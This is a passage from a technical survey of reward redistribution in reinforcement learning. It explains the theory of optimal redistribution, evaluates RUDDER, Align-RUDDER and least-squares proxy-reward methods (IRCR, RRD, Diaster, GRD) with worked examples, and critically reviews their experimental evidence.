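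Patil and colleagues instead base the split on the action values of an optimal policy, which they approximate because the exact values are not known in advance. In the example, this split gives a reward of 10 for taking the key, right from the start of training. A beginner that opens the door only half the time then has a $\kappa$ of −5 after taking the key, because each failure to open the door yields 10 less than opening it. The split is therefore not optimal for the beginner in the technical sense, but its immediate rewards already favour the right actions. In the purse problem, this makes it more useful to the beginner than the split that matches the beginner's own policy.

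### Why the reward depends on the previous step

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution is in general not Markov. For example, two paths might lead to the same pair of final states, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. If the left path reaches the better state half the time and the right path 90 per cent of the time, their expected returns are 5 and 9. Under Theorem 2, the reward for reaching the better state is then 5 after the left path and 1 after the right, so it depends on the path as well as the final state.

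A Markov reward would have to pay the same amounts, $x$ for the better state and $y$ for the worse one, after either path. For $\kappa$ to be zero on both paths, it would need

$$0.5x+0.5y=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9x+0.1y=0$$

The only solution is $x=y=0$. The agent would then have to receive its whole return on the path, before chance decides between 10 and 0, so the episodes could not keep their totals. The general proof uses the same argument with a matrix of transition probabilities in place of the two equations. The key-and-door split avoids the conflict because the state at the door records whether the agent has the key, and therefore which first reward it received.

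A reward may depend on more than the previous step, as it often does when a model reads the whole sequence so far. Patil and colleagues show that differences of action values are still sufficient for an optimal redistribution in this case. They are no longer necessary, because $\kappa$ averages over the histories that lead to the same state and action. A rule could leave an expected future reward of +3 after one history and −3 after another equally likely one, and $\kappa$ would still be zero. Excluding such rules requires the expected future reward to be the same for every history that ends in the same state and action.

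### The optimal reward for a token

The difference in Theorem 2 splits into two parts:

$$q(s_t,a_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\bigl[q(s_t,a_t)-v(s_t)\bigr]+\bigl[v(s_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the advantage of the current action. The second is the change in expected return caused by the last state transition. When the agent has the key, the coin comes up and the agent opens the door, the reward of 7 is the sum of an advantage of 5 and a contribution of 2 from the coin. The agent receives the 2 whichever action it takes at the door, so this part adds noise but doesn't favour either action.

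When a language model writes text without outside tools, transitions are deterministic, so the value of having written a token is the value of the new prefix and the second bracket is always zero. In symbols, $q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=v(s_t)$ and $q(s_t,a_t)=v(s_{t+1})$. The optimal reward for a token is therefore

$$q(s_t,a_t)-v(s_t)=v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t)$$

A token's redistributed reward is both its advantage and the change in value from one prefix to the next. The first token also receives the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting a baseline removes it. If the model calls a search engine or runs a program, the result can also change the expected return. The next action receives that change as reward, so an action that follows a lucky search result gets credit for the luck.

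With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a prefix is the probability that the model will succeed from there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat this case separately, with each reward equal to the change in the success probability. Suppose a model solves a problem 25 per cent of the time. In one response, 3,000 sound tokens raise the probability to 60 per cent, an algebra mistake lowers it to 10 per cent, and the final answer is wrong. The sound tokens share a reward of +0.35, the mistake gets −0.5 and the remaining tokens share −0.1. These rewards and the initial 0.25 add up to zero, which is the true return. GRPO would penalise the sound tokens as much as the mistake.

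### What this adds to a critic

PPO's critic already estimates the value of each prefix. The simplest way to compute an advantage from these values is to subtract the current prefix's value from the next prefix's value and add any immediate reward. For text with a single final reward, a perfect critic's advantages would therefore equal the optimal redistribution, and replacing the final reward with that redistribution would gain nothing.

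The similarity also holds for imperfect estimates. Suppose a model predicts the return after each token, the token rewards are the differences between successive predictions, and a final correction makes the total match the true return. The rewards from a given token onward add up to the return minus the prediction just before that token. Training on this sum is ordinary Monte Carlo learning with the prediction as a baseline. It is unbiased even if the prediction is poor, but it keeps the noise from later tokens. Using only the token's own reward removes that noise but carries any prediction error into the gradient. The usual advantage estimators in PPO offer the same choice, with a parameter $\lambda$ to set intermediate trade-offs.

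Any benefit must therefore come from value estimates that are better or easier to obtain. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that their method learns the important differences before it learns accurate values. They say they first tried using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads sequences and stores information from earlier steps, as a value function, and that this failed. Returns vary most at the start of an episode, where the value function has to make its earliest predictions. The network learned to store key events by correcting its errors at the end of the episode, where less randomness remains, and the change in its prediction at those events gave a usable reward. They report that redistribution solved The Choice, the task in which only the first action matters, while the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function. They did not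 include those results in the paper, so this part of the argument has less support than the theorems.

### The circularity

Computing an optimal redistribution requires the action values of the original problem, but an agent that knew these could choose the best action without redistributed rewards. In the key-and-door example, the noise-free reward of 5 took 116 episodes to estimate to within a standard error of 0.5. If averaging returns is the only way to find it, redistribution saves no episodes.

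For text, estimating the value of a prefix by sampling continuations takes a lot of computation. If the success probability is near one half, measuring the change in value between two prefixes with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 continuations from each prefix. Doing this at 50 points in one response would require 40,000 continuations. Researchers therefore look for substitutes. *RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over segments of a reasoning model's response, reports that its estimates agree well with thorough sampling and require much less computation.

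Learning from complete episodes is one way out of the circle. In the key-and-door problem, the return varies widely after the agent takes the key, but the whole episode determines it exactly. Four episodes, one for each combination of coin and door, show every possible return after taking the key. The agent knows how often it opens the door and can learn the odds of the coin from any episode, so it can calculate the 5 without averaging over a hundred returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe this as turning reinforcement learning into pattern recognition. It reduces the number of episodes needed only if the model finds regularities that many episodes share. If every episode is different and the model cannot generalise, it still has to average over many returns.

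The estimates also don't need to be exact. Patil and colleagues argue that complex tasks consist of subtasks, so the action values of a good policy stay nearly flat and jump when the agent completes a subtask, such as finding a key. A model then only needs to find a few large jumps. If it estimates the value of taking the key as 4 instead of 5, the second rewards average 1 instead of 0, but taking the key still looks better than leaving it. An agent that uses only immediate rewards chooses wrongly only if the error reverses the order of the two actions. When the purse is in the room and the door is always open, taking the key is worth 10, and an error of more than 3 can reverse the order.

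*RED* (2024), which rewards each token with the change in a score computed from a reward model, likewise states that a non-optimal redistribution can lead to good learning. Such a redistribution is safe only if its totals are right. If the learner uses each token's reward alone, $\kappa$ must also differ little between the tokens the model could have chosen.

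## RUDDER: learning the redistribution by predicting the return

The optimal redistribution depends on action values that the agent does not have when training starts. RUDDER (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards") approximates it by supervised learning, which turns credit assignment into a regression problem. A network learns to predict the return from complete episodes whose returns are known. The agent then receives a reward whenever the prediction changes.

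### From predictions to rewards

Let $\hat g_t$ be the network's prediction of the final return after it has read the episode up to step $t$, and let $G$ be the true return. The redistributed reward for step $t$ is

$$R_t=\hat g_t-\hat g_{t-1}$$

and the first step receives $\hat g_0$. These rewards add up to the last prediction, $\hat g_T$. After the last action, the agent also receives a compensation reward of $G-\hat g_T$, which restores the true total.

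Suppose a half-trained network predicts 4 after the agent takes the key, and 10 after the coin comes up and the agent opens the door. The two choices then receive rewards of 4 and 6. The true return is 12, so the remaining 2 is the compensation. A perfect network would predict 5 and then 12, which gives the optimal split of 5 and 7.

The training target at every step is the final return. Many episodes begin alike and end differently, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average return given the episode so far. For video games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give most weight to the error at the last step. At a tenth of that weight, they add the average error over all steps and several auxiliary errors, such as the error in predicting the network's own output ten steps ahead. These added terms encourage the network to detect an event when it happens, even if later states also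 reveal it.

### Contribution and sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis and contribution analysis are two ways to measure how an action affected a prediction. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the prediction would change if the action changed slightly, which is a gradient. Backpropagation through a model, an older family of methods, trains policies with this gradient. Contribution analysis measures how much the action added to the prediction.

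Sensitivity analysis can greatly understate how much an action contributes to the return. Suppose the network's output has levelled off near its maximum because the agent has the key and has opened the door. A slight change to the input for taking the key then barely changes the prediction, although the agent would lose 10 without the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider this the main drawback of sensitivity analysis, along with unstable gradients and local minima.

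They consider three kinds of contribution analysis:

- Differences of predictions, as described above.
- Integrated gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real episode and adds up the effect of each part along the way.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the inputs while keeping the sum constant.

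The last two methods use the complete episode, so the share they give an early action depends on what the agent did later. Suppose a network computes the bonus of 10 by multiplying an input for the key by an input for the door. Relative to a baseline with neither, integrated gradients assigns 5 to each choice if the agent makes both, and nothing to either if the door stays shut. An agent that opens the door half the time therefore earns either 5 or 0 for taking the key, depending on its later choice. The average is 2.5, half of what the optimal redistribution gives.

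Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences for this reason. According to their analysis, integrated gradients can produce more variance than the original delayed reward, while differences move all the noise of the return into the compensation. If two consecutive predictions are off by the same amount, the error cancels in their difference. Using differences also lets the agent receive its rewards during the episode.

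### Explaining away

In an MDP with a single final reward, the last state must contain all the information that affects the reward. A network can therefore predict the return from the last state and ignore the rest of the episode. In the key-and-door example, it could base its final prediction only on whether the agent has the key at the end. That prediction would be accurate, but the network's output would not change when the agent takes the key, so that action would receive no redistributed reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

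RUDDER addresses this by giving the network the differences between consecutive states and actions. An indicator that is 0 before the agent has the key and 1 afterwards has a difference of 1 at the step where the agent gets the key and 0 at every other step. The network must store this event to predict the return, and doing so lets its prediction change when the agent gets the key.

A network that predicted the return correctly at every step would reward the key whatever form its input took. The difference inputs matter during training because the late predictions become accurate first. If the network can make those predictions accurately without information about earlier events, training does less to make it store those events.

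The theory assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so none contains information about earlier ones. Many tasks violate this assumption. For example, if a locked door opens only for an agent with a key, the change from shut to open shows that the agent took the key earlier. In the Atari experiments, the network also receives the current frame alongside the difference between frames, and it can infer past events from that frame too. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" attributes the method's poor result in the game Double Dunk to explaining away.

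### The compensation reward

The compensation equals the network's error in its last prediction. This error comes from randomness in the final reward and from the network's own mistakes. If the network is perfect, only the randomness remains and the compensation averages zero, so the redistribution is optimal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell the two sources apart early in training.

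The compensation keeps the optimal policies unchanged even if the network predicts the return poorly, but it helps only a learner that adds up later rewards. In the example above, a learner that averages immediate rewards still values the key at 4, no matter how many times it receives a compensation of 2 at the end.

The RUDDER experiments also used a version that spreads the compensation evenly over all steps, which makes the reward for an early action depend on how the episode ended. With the numbers above, the two choices would receive 5 and 7. If the coin had come down and the final prediction had been too high, the same key would have received less than 4, so some of the noise comes back.

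### Why a network with memory

RUDDER uses an LSTM to predict the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that taking differences between a feedforward network's predictions would create spurious rewards. A feedforward network has no memory, so it makes a new estimate from each state and action. If the expected return stays at 5 for three steps but the network predicts 5.4, 4.7 and 5.2, the agent receives rewards of −0.7 and +0.5 for steps that didn't change the expected return.

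An LSTM stores information in memory cells. Without the usual forget gate, which RUDDER leaves out, the content of a cell follows the rule

$$c_t=c_{t-1}+i_t\,z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the new input and the input gate $i_t$ lies between 0 and 1. While the gate is closed, the content stays the same, and so does the prediction if it depends only on the memory. An LSTM that wrongly predicts 5.4 at all three steps produces no spurious reward. The Atari version starts with a gate bias of about −5, which leaves the gate less than 1 per cent open, so that the network begins by storing almost nothing.

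The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because they all use an LSTM and none measures how much worse a feedforward network would have been.

### Finding episodes to learn from

The network cannot learn what earns a reward if none of its training episodes contain one. RUDDER therefore adds two components, which it uses on Atari but not on the three main artificial tasks.

Safe exploration makes the agent try unusual actions while avoiding those with very low scores under its policy. The agent picks at random among all actions whose normalised score exceeds a threshold, starting at a random point in a game and continuing for a random length of time. Two of the eight parallel agents did this, and the resulting steps trained the redistribution network but not the policy.

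The lessons replay buffer holds up to 128 stretches of play. RUDDER ranks them by the network's prediction error and by how far their return is from the average, giving the two equal weight, and replaces the lowest-ranked stretch when a higher-ranked one arrives. During training, it samples stretches with large prediction errors more often.

Each stretch is 512 steps long, and if the game continues past its end, the policy's critic estimates the remaining reward. This saves computation, but credit for later rewards then depends on an ordinary value function, which RUDDER was supposed to improve on. The gradients also stop after 128 steps, so an error at the end of a stretch cannot directly train the network to store an event from its beginning.

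### Three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed each of their three main tasks to expose a weakness of a rival method. All three are small enough for the agent to store its action values in a table. To explore, the agents took a random action 20 per cent of the time. The results cover 100 trials for each method and delay. In the grid world and in Trace-Back, the learning time is the number of episodes the agent takes to reach 90 per cent of the best possible return.

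In the grid world, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. The agent starts $d$ cells from the bomb on a 31 by 31 grid and has $1.5d$ steps. If it visits the bomb, it receives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability one half. Each step towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each step away gives a small positive one, so moving away looks better until the agent has learned the value of the delayed reward. RUDDER was faster than Q-learning with eligibility traces, Monte Carlo learning and Monte Carlo tree search (which plans by simulating many continuations), with p-values below $10^{-12}$. The appendix describes this experiment differently, with 300 runs and 30 per cent exploration.

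The Choice, in which only the first action affects the expected return, tests the noise of Monte Carlo learning. The task counted as solved when the agent chose the better first action as often as its exploration rate allowed.

Trace-Back tests potential-based shaping. The agent has 20 moves on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. If its first two moves are up and then right, it loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other first two moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves have no effect. The shaping methods used potentials built from RUDDER's redistribution. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to solve the second and third tasks.

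| Task and method | Shorter delay | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| **The Choice** | 10 steps | 35 steps |
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning with traces | 66,141 | 383,422 |
| **Trace-Back** | 6 steps | 20 steps |
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,049 |
| Look-back advice (best potential) | 4,036 | 35,852 |
| Q-learning with traces | 14,720 | 186,874 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, as the theory predicts if the network finds the decisive actions. The figures for Trace-Back, like those for The Choice, do not support the paper's claim that the advantage over the other methods is exponential in the delay. The learning time for Q-learning grew roughly with the square of the delay. If it had continued to grow exponentially at its rate between delays of 6 and 10 steps, it would have reached almost 700,000 episodes at 20 steps, nearly four times the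 observed number.

The Trace-Back comparison leaves out Monte Carlo learning. The stated reason is that the task is about passing information backwards, which Monte Carlo learning does not do, but according to the appendix it can solve the task very fast. Trace-Back therefore shows that RUDDER beats shaping and temporal difference learning, but not that it beats Monte Carlo learning, the simplest alternative. The comparison in The Choice is stronger because it includes both temporal difference and Monte Carlo learning. Learning time in all three tasks is measured in episodes, which leaves out the computation needed to train the LSTM.

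### Results on Atari games

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained agents on 52 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three random seeds. They trained the policy on a weighted mix of advantages from the original and the redistributed rewards, with weights that depended on the error in the network's last prediction. With returns scaled to lie between −10 and 10, an error of 1 gave the two sources equal weight, and an error of 2 or more gave the redistributed rewards no weight.

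This limits the damage from a network that predicts the return badly, but it doesn't detect one that predicts it correctly while crediting the wrong steps.

RUDDER had the higher average score over the whole of training, which the authors use as a measure of learning speed, in 32 games, and the baseline in 20. In the last ten games of training, RUDDER scored higher in 29 and the baseline in 23. The authors then selected four games in which high scores depend on delayed rewards:

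| Game | PPO baseline | With RUDDER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | +241% |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | +197% |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | +65% |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | +195% |

The redistributed rewards make sense in several of these games. In Bowling, RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, long before the game awarded any points. In Venture, it rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and moving towards the treasure. In Seaquest, it rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill the submarine's oxygen.

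The overall counts are weak evidence. If each game were a fair coin toss between the two methods, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about 13 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The table of scores also gives averages over only three seeds, with no measure of spread. Outside the four selected games, there were large changes in both directions, with the final score rising by 307 per cent in Phoenix and falling by 77 per cent in Gopher. The improvement in the four delayed-reward games is consistent and mostly large, but the paper does not say that these games were chosen before the results were seen.

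The baseline was a modified version of PPO. The usual version keeps only the sign of each reward, so a large delayed reward counts no more than a small immediate one. The baseline instead divided rewards by the largest return so far, which keeps their proportions. It also added safe exploration and an automatic adjustment of the policy's randomness. The settings were tuned for the baseline and then used unchanged with RUDDER. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what redistribution adds to this agent, but it does not show how RUDDER compares with unmodified PPO. Safe exploration may have held the baseline back, because the exploration steps did not train the policy and the baseline had no redistribution network to benefit from them.

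The RUDDER paper attributes most of the failures to the LSTM. It learned slowly in Breakout and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert. In Hero, it produced spurious rewards, and the final score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. The compensation reward does not prevent this kind of failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, neither agent scored, because exploration never found a reward to redistribute.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues name three general limits of RUDDER. It may not help when rewards are not delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time. The LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. Redistribution can also introduce spurious rewards that disturb learning.

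### Learning from a few demonstrations

RUDDER needs successful episodes, and in a complex task an agent may not find any in a reasonable time. People can supply demonstrations, but usually only a few, and an LSTM needs many examples. Demonstrations also contain only high returns, so the network can't learn what distinguishes them from low-return episodes unless someone adds failed ones. Align-RUDDER, a later version by Patil and colleagues, replaces the LSTM with a technique biologists use to compare proteins.

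Related proteins share stretches of their sequence even after long evolution. Alignment programs find these stretches by placing the sequences side by side and inserting gaps where they differ. Successful episodes of the same task may likewise share key events. If one player collects wood, builds a table and mines stone, and another does the same but digs up dirt after collecting wood, the alignment puts a gap in the first player's sequence opposite the dirt and matches the other events.

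The method has five steps:

1. It turns each demonstration into a sequence of events by grouping similar changes of state. About 20 kinds of event work well. With many more, good alignments become hard to distinguish from random ones.
2. It sets the score for matching two events. An event that makes up a fraction $p$ of the demonstrations scores $1/p$ when matched with itself, and a mismatch usually gets a small negative score. A rare event with $p=0.02$ therefore scores 50, while a common one with $p=0.5$ scores 2.
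3. A standard alignment program, ClustalW, aligns all the demonstrations.
4. The aligned columns give a profile, a table of scores for each event at each position.
5. The method aligns the agent's episode so far with the profile after every step. The redistributed reward is proportional to the change in the alignment score.

Patil and colleagues scale these rewards so that their total matches the average return of the demonstrations, then add a correction at the end of each episode to restore its true return. The correction averages zero for the demonstrations but not necessarily for the agent. For example, if success is worth 1 and an agent completes three of four equally weighted events before failing, it receives 0.75 along the way and a correction of −0.75 at the end.

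The profile measures how closely the agent follows the demonstrators' strategy. An agent that finds a better strategy gets little reward from the alignment and has to learn from the correction. The same happens if the demonstrators shared no strategy. The paper notes that the reward then effectively returns to the end of the episode.

They first tested whether alignment finds the right events. In a one-dimensional world where the agent must collect a key and open a chest, they trained an alignment model and an LSTM on 2, 5 or 10 episodes. The alignment model detected 96 per cent of the important events on average, and the LSTM detected 46 per cent. The criterion was fairly lenient, since an event counted as detected if its redistributed reward exceeded the average for the episode.

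Align-RUDDER was compared with other methods in two grid worlds, one with four rooms and one with eight. A portal led from the first room to the second and changed its position between episodes, so copying the demonstrations was not enough. Learning speed was measured over 100 trials as the number of episodes a method needed to reach 80 per cent of the demonstrators' average return. With ten demonstrations or fewer, Align-RUDDER was significantly faster than the LSTM version of RUDDER and three methods designed for learning from demonstrations, with p-values below $10^{-10}$ for four rooms and $10^{-19}$ for eight.

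### The Minecraft diamond

The most ambitious test used Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials and build a series of tools before mining a diamond. Patil and colleagues rewarded the agent only for the diamond, although the standard version of the task also gives intermediate rewards. They aligned the ten shortest successful demonstrations, using 19 kinds of event, and treated positions with a high redistributed reward as sub-goals, which divided the task into 31 sub-tasks. A separate agent learned each sub-task, first by imitating the demonstrations and then by training with PPO. A main agent called these agents in the order of the alignment but could deviate from it.

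The system mined a diamond in 0.1 per cent of attempts. With a 50 per cent chance of completing each sub-task, it would have succeeded about 5 times in 10 billion. If all the sub-tasks were equally hard, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean completing each one about 80 per cent of the time. The agent did worse on the later sub-tasks because it rarely got far enough to practise them.

According to Patil and colleagues, no earlier method that learned its own sub-goals had mined a diamond. They compare Align-RUDDER, which was limited to 8 million training steps, with ForgER++, which used hand-designed rules for the sub-goals and had no limit on training steps. ForgER++ mined a diamond in 0.0667 per cent of attempts, or 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 1,000 for Align-RUDDER. Rates this low usually come from very few successes, so the difference doesn't establish which system is better.

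The result mainly supports alignment as a way to find sub-goals. Within each sub-task, the agent still received its reward at the end, but after a much shorter delay. Imitation and the division into separate agents also contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of redistribution. The claim that ten demonstrations were enough also needs some caution, because the imitation stage probably used more than ten of the dataset's 117 demonstrations. All ten aligned players mined a diamond, yet according to the paper, the later sub-tasks had less demonstration data because not all players reached them.

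### Two other ways to bridge long gaps

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung et al., 2018) introduced Temporal Value Transport, which gives the agent an external memory. When the agent reads strongly from something it stored much earlier, the algorithm adds part of the agent's current value estimate to the reward at that earlier time. The early action then gets credit without information having to pass through every step in between.

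However, the algorithm adds reward without taking any away, so it does not preserve returns. Suppose one route returns 10 and triggers a recall that adds 5 to an earlier step, while another returns 12 and triggers none. The totals become 15 and 12, so the worse route looks better. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object more generally that the method does not guarantee that optimal policies stay the same and does not bring expected future rewards close to zero.

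Hindsight credit assignment (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) changes how much each reward counts towards an earlier action, without changing the rewards themselves. It learns the probability that the agent took an action, given a later state or the final return, and divides this by the policy's probability of taking that action. In the key-and-door example, the agent takes the key half the time. Every episode that returned 12 or 8 included the key, so these returns get a weight of 2. Only a third of the episodes that returned 2 or −2 included it, so these returns get a weight of 2/3. The weighted average over all episodes is 5, the correct action value for taking the key.

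With exact probabilities, the method therefore preserves the expected value of every action, and so the optimal policies. Errors in the learned probabilities bias these values, and no compensation reward corrects the bias. Using a later state as evidence also helps little when that state records the earlier action, as a text prefix does, because the action's hindsight probability is then always 0 or 1.

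## Learning a reward for each step from episode totals

RUDDER trains a network to predict the return and rewards the agent when the prediction changes. A second family of methods learns the rewards directly, by fitting a function $\hat r(s,a)$, the proxy reward, so that its values add up to the return in every episode. The agent then trains on the proxy reward instead of the delayed one.

Such a proxy reward usually depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov and a critic can use the Bellman equation. It also suits off-policy algorithms, which reuse steps collected by earlier versions of the policy, because the agent can recompute an old step's reward whenever the learned reward function improves. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that RUDDER is less suited to off-policy learning because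 its predictions need episodes from the current policy.

These methods assume that the return is at least roughly a sum of separate rewards for each step. Ren and colleagues give as examples the distance a robot runs and the number of products made in a given time. The assumption can fail when the reward depends on a combination of choices.

### Fitting the totals by least squares

Let $D$ be the stored episodes, $G(\tau)$ the return of episode $\tau$, and $T$ its number of steps. The standard objective is to minimise the squared difference between the return and the sum of the proxy rewards:

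$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\Bigl[\Bigl(G(\tau)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed the simplest version, with few enough states and actions to give each state-action pair its own reward. Estimating these rewards from episode returns is ordinary linear regression. Suppose one episode visits pair A twice and pair B once and has a return of 7, while another visits each pair once and has a return of 4. Solving the two equations gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1.

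With a neural network, the objective takes a lot of computation when episodes are long. The network has to evaluate every step to compare the sum of its predicted rewards with the episode's single return. An update that uses four 1,000-step episodes requires 4,000 evaluations.

### Many rewards fit the same totals

The equations often have more than one solution. In the key-and-door problem, the state at the door records whether the agent has the key. If the proxy gives a reward of $x$ for taking the key, then rewards of $12-x$, $2-x$, $8-x$ and $-2-x$ at the door fit all four returns exactly. Setting $x=5$ gives the optimal redistribution for an agent that chooses at random, while $x=0$ leaves the whole reward at the end. The squared error is zero in both cases, so no amount of data would help to choose between them.

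All these solutions preserve the episode totals and therefore the optimal policies. They differ only by potential-based shaping, with a potential of $x$ while the agent holds the key. But they delay different amounts of reward, because the expected future reward after taking the key is $5-x$.

Ren and colleagues make the same point about large problems. An agent observes far fewer returns than steps, so some proxy rewards can fit the returns well but do little to guide learning. A method therefore needs a way to choose among the rewards that fit. Efroni and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of each reward. In the key-and-door problem, a very weak penalty selects $x=4$, which minimises the sum of the squares of $x$ and the four rewards at the door.

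### Giving every step an equal share

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, proposed a much simpler rule, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). It divides each return equally among the steps of the episode, and then averages the shares that a state-action pair has received across episodes. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward of a pair is the average return of all past episodes that contain it:

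$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\bigl[G(\tau)\mid (s,a)\in\tau\bigr]$$

In the key-and-door problem, equal division gives an average reward of 2.5 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. With the key, the rewards at the door are 6, 1, 4 and −1, each half of its episode's return. The totals are wrong (the best episode adds up to 8.5 instead of 12), but every comparison between two actions is correct.

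IRCR assigns a reward to each step without training a network to predict it. In the version for robot control, the agent stores each step with the return of its episode, rescaled so that the worst return so far is 0 and the best is 1, and uses this number as the reward for that step. The critic is trained on many similar steps from different episodes, so it averages their rewards.

The rule gives a high reward even to an action that has no effect if it happens to occur in good episodes, and only further experience can distinguish it from actions that helped. The rule can also favour long episodes, because rescaled rewards are never negative and add up over more steps. A 40-step episode with a rescaled return of 0.8 collects 32, while a 100-step episode with a rescaled return of 0.5 collects 50. Discounting by 0.99 per step reduces the gap but doesn't reverse the order. This bias would be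 harmful in a task that the agent should finish quickly, but it may help a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls.

Gangwani and colleagues expect each round of IRCR training to produce a somewhat better policy on average, because the proxy rewards are positively correlated with the returns. They compare IRCR to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples a population of policies and moves towards the best of them. They leave a proof of convergence to future work.

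### Fitting a random part of the episode

Randomized return decomposition (RRD), by Ren and colleagues, uses sampling to reduce the computation that least squares requires. It draws $K$ different steps at random from the episode, adds up their proxy rewards and multiplies the sum by $T/K$. On average, the result equals the sum of the proxy rewards over the whole episode. RRD then trains the network to make this estimate match the return.

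Sampling also changes the objective. The expected square of a noisy error is the square of its average plus its variance, so the new loss is

$$L_K(\theta)=L(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\Bigl[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\bigl(\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the proxy rewards within one episode. The extra term penalises rewards that vary from step to step, and $K$ sets its strength.

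If $K=T$, the extra term is zero and RRD is ordinary least squares. If $K=1$, the network estimates the whole return from a single step. Its best prediction for that step is the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$, which is uniform redistribution. Ren and colleagues prove this for episodes of equal length. Values of $K$ between 1 and $T$ give methods between these two.

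The default for robot control is $K=64$, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Each update uses four such samples, for a total of 256 steps instead of up to 4,000. For a 1,000-step episode, the last factor in the formula is about 0.015, compared with about 1 for $K=1$. The penalty still matters because this factor is multiplied by $T^2$, which is a million. If the proxy rewards in the episode have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of their total has a standard deviation of about 121.

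Among fits with the same squared error, the penalty selects the one with the most even rewards, which does not necessarily remove the delay. In the key-and-door problem, the exact fit that is most even on average has $x=2.5$, so half of the key's value still arrives later.

Ren and colleagues tested whether the penalty is useful or only a side effect of sampling. They subtracted an unbiased estimate of the variance from the loss, which restores the ordinary least-squares objective without using every step. This version learned more slowly and ended with worse policies in most of their tasks. They also tried values of $K$ from 1 to 128, keeping steps per update at 256. Larger values generally did better, but gains beyond 64 were marginal except in HalfCheetah, the task with the longest episodes.

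### Cutting the episode in two

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diaster, a method that trains a recurrent network to score whole stretches of an episode instead of single steps. Diaster cuts each episode at a random point and trains the network so that the scores of the two parts add up to the return. A score can depend on the order and combination of the steps in its stretch, which a sum of separate rewards cannot capture.

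Diaster calculates a step's contribution by scoring the episode up to and including that step, then subtracting the score of the episode up to the previous step. RUDDER also takes differences, but its predictions partway through an episode include the reward the agent can still expect to earn, while Diaster's scores cover only the steps taken so far.

This contribution depends on the history, so Diaster trains a second network to predict it from the current state and action alone, which averages it over the histories that lead to that state. Lin and colleagues prove that using these predictions as rewards preserves the optimal policy if the scores match the returns. Averaging over histories shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, as the offset does in the optimal redistribution.

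The proof averages over the histories that the current policy produces. The algorithm samples from stored episodes, many of which come from older policies, so in practice the result holds only approximately.

Lin and colleagues tested both parts of the design. When they removed the second network and trained on the history-dependent differences, results were worse in all four tasks they tried. They also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network learns only to predict the whole episode's return, and with a cut after every step, the method becomes ordinary least squares. Neither extreme performed acceptably in any of four tasks, and one or five cuts worked best.

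### Finding the variables that matter

A robot's state may consist of a hundred numbers, only a few of which affect the reward. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), a method designed to identify those few while fitting the returns. GRD assumes a causal graph with links from the parts of the state and action to the reward and to the next state, and learns a probability for each possible link.

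The training loss has three parts. The first trains the reward function, which receives only the variables linked to the reward, using the squared error between the return and the sum of the proxy rewards. The second trains a model of the environment using the likelihood of each observed next state. The third penalizes links to keep the graph sparse. The policy then receives only the variables that affect the reward, directly or through later states.

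Zhang and colleagues also claim to solve the problem of multiple fits. They state that the graph, the reward function and the reward at each step are all identifiable, meaning that the observed states, actions and returns determine them. Their proposition assumes that:

- the return is the discounted sum of Markov rewards;
- no hidden variable affects several of the observed ones;
- variables at the same time step do not affect each other;
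- variables are independent in the data when the graph implies that they are (the global Markov condition), and only then (faithfulness).

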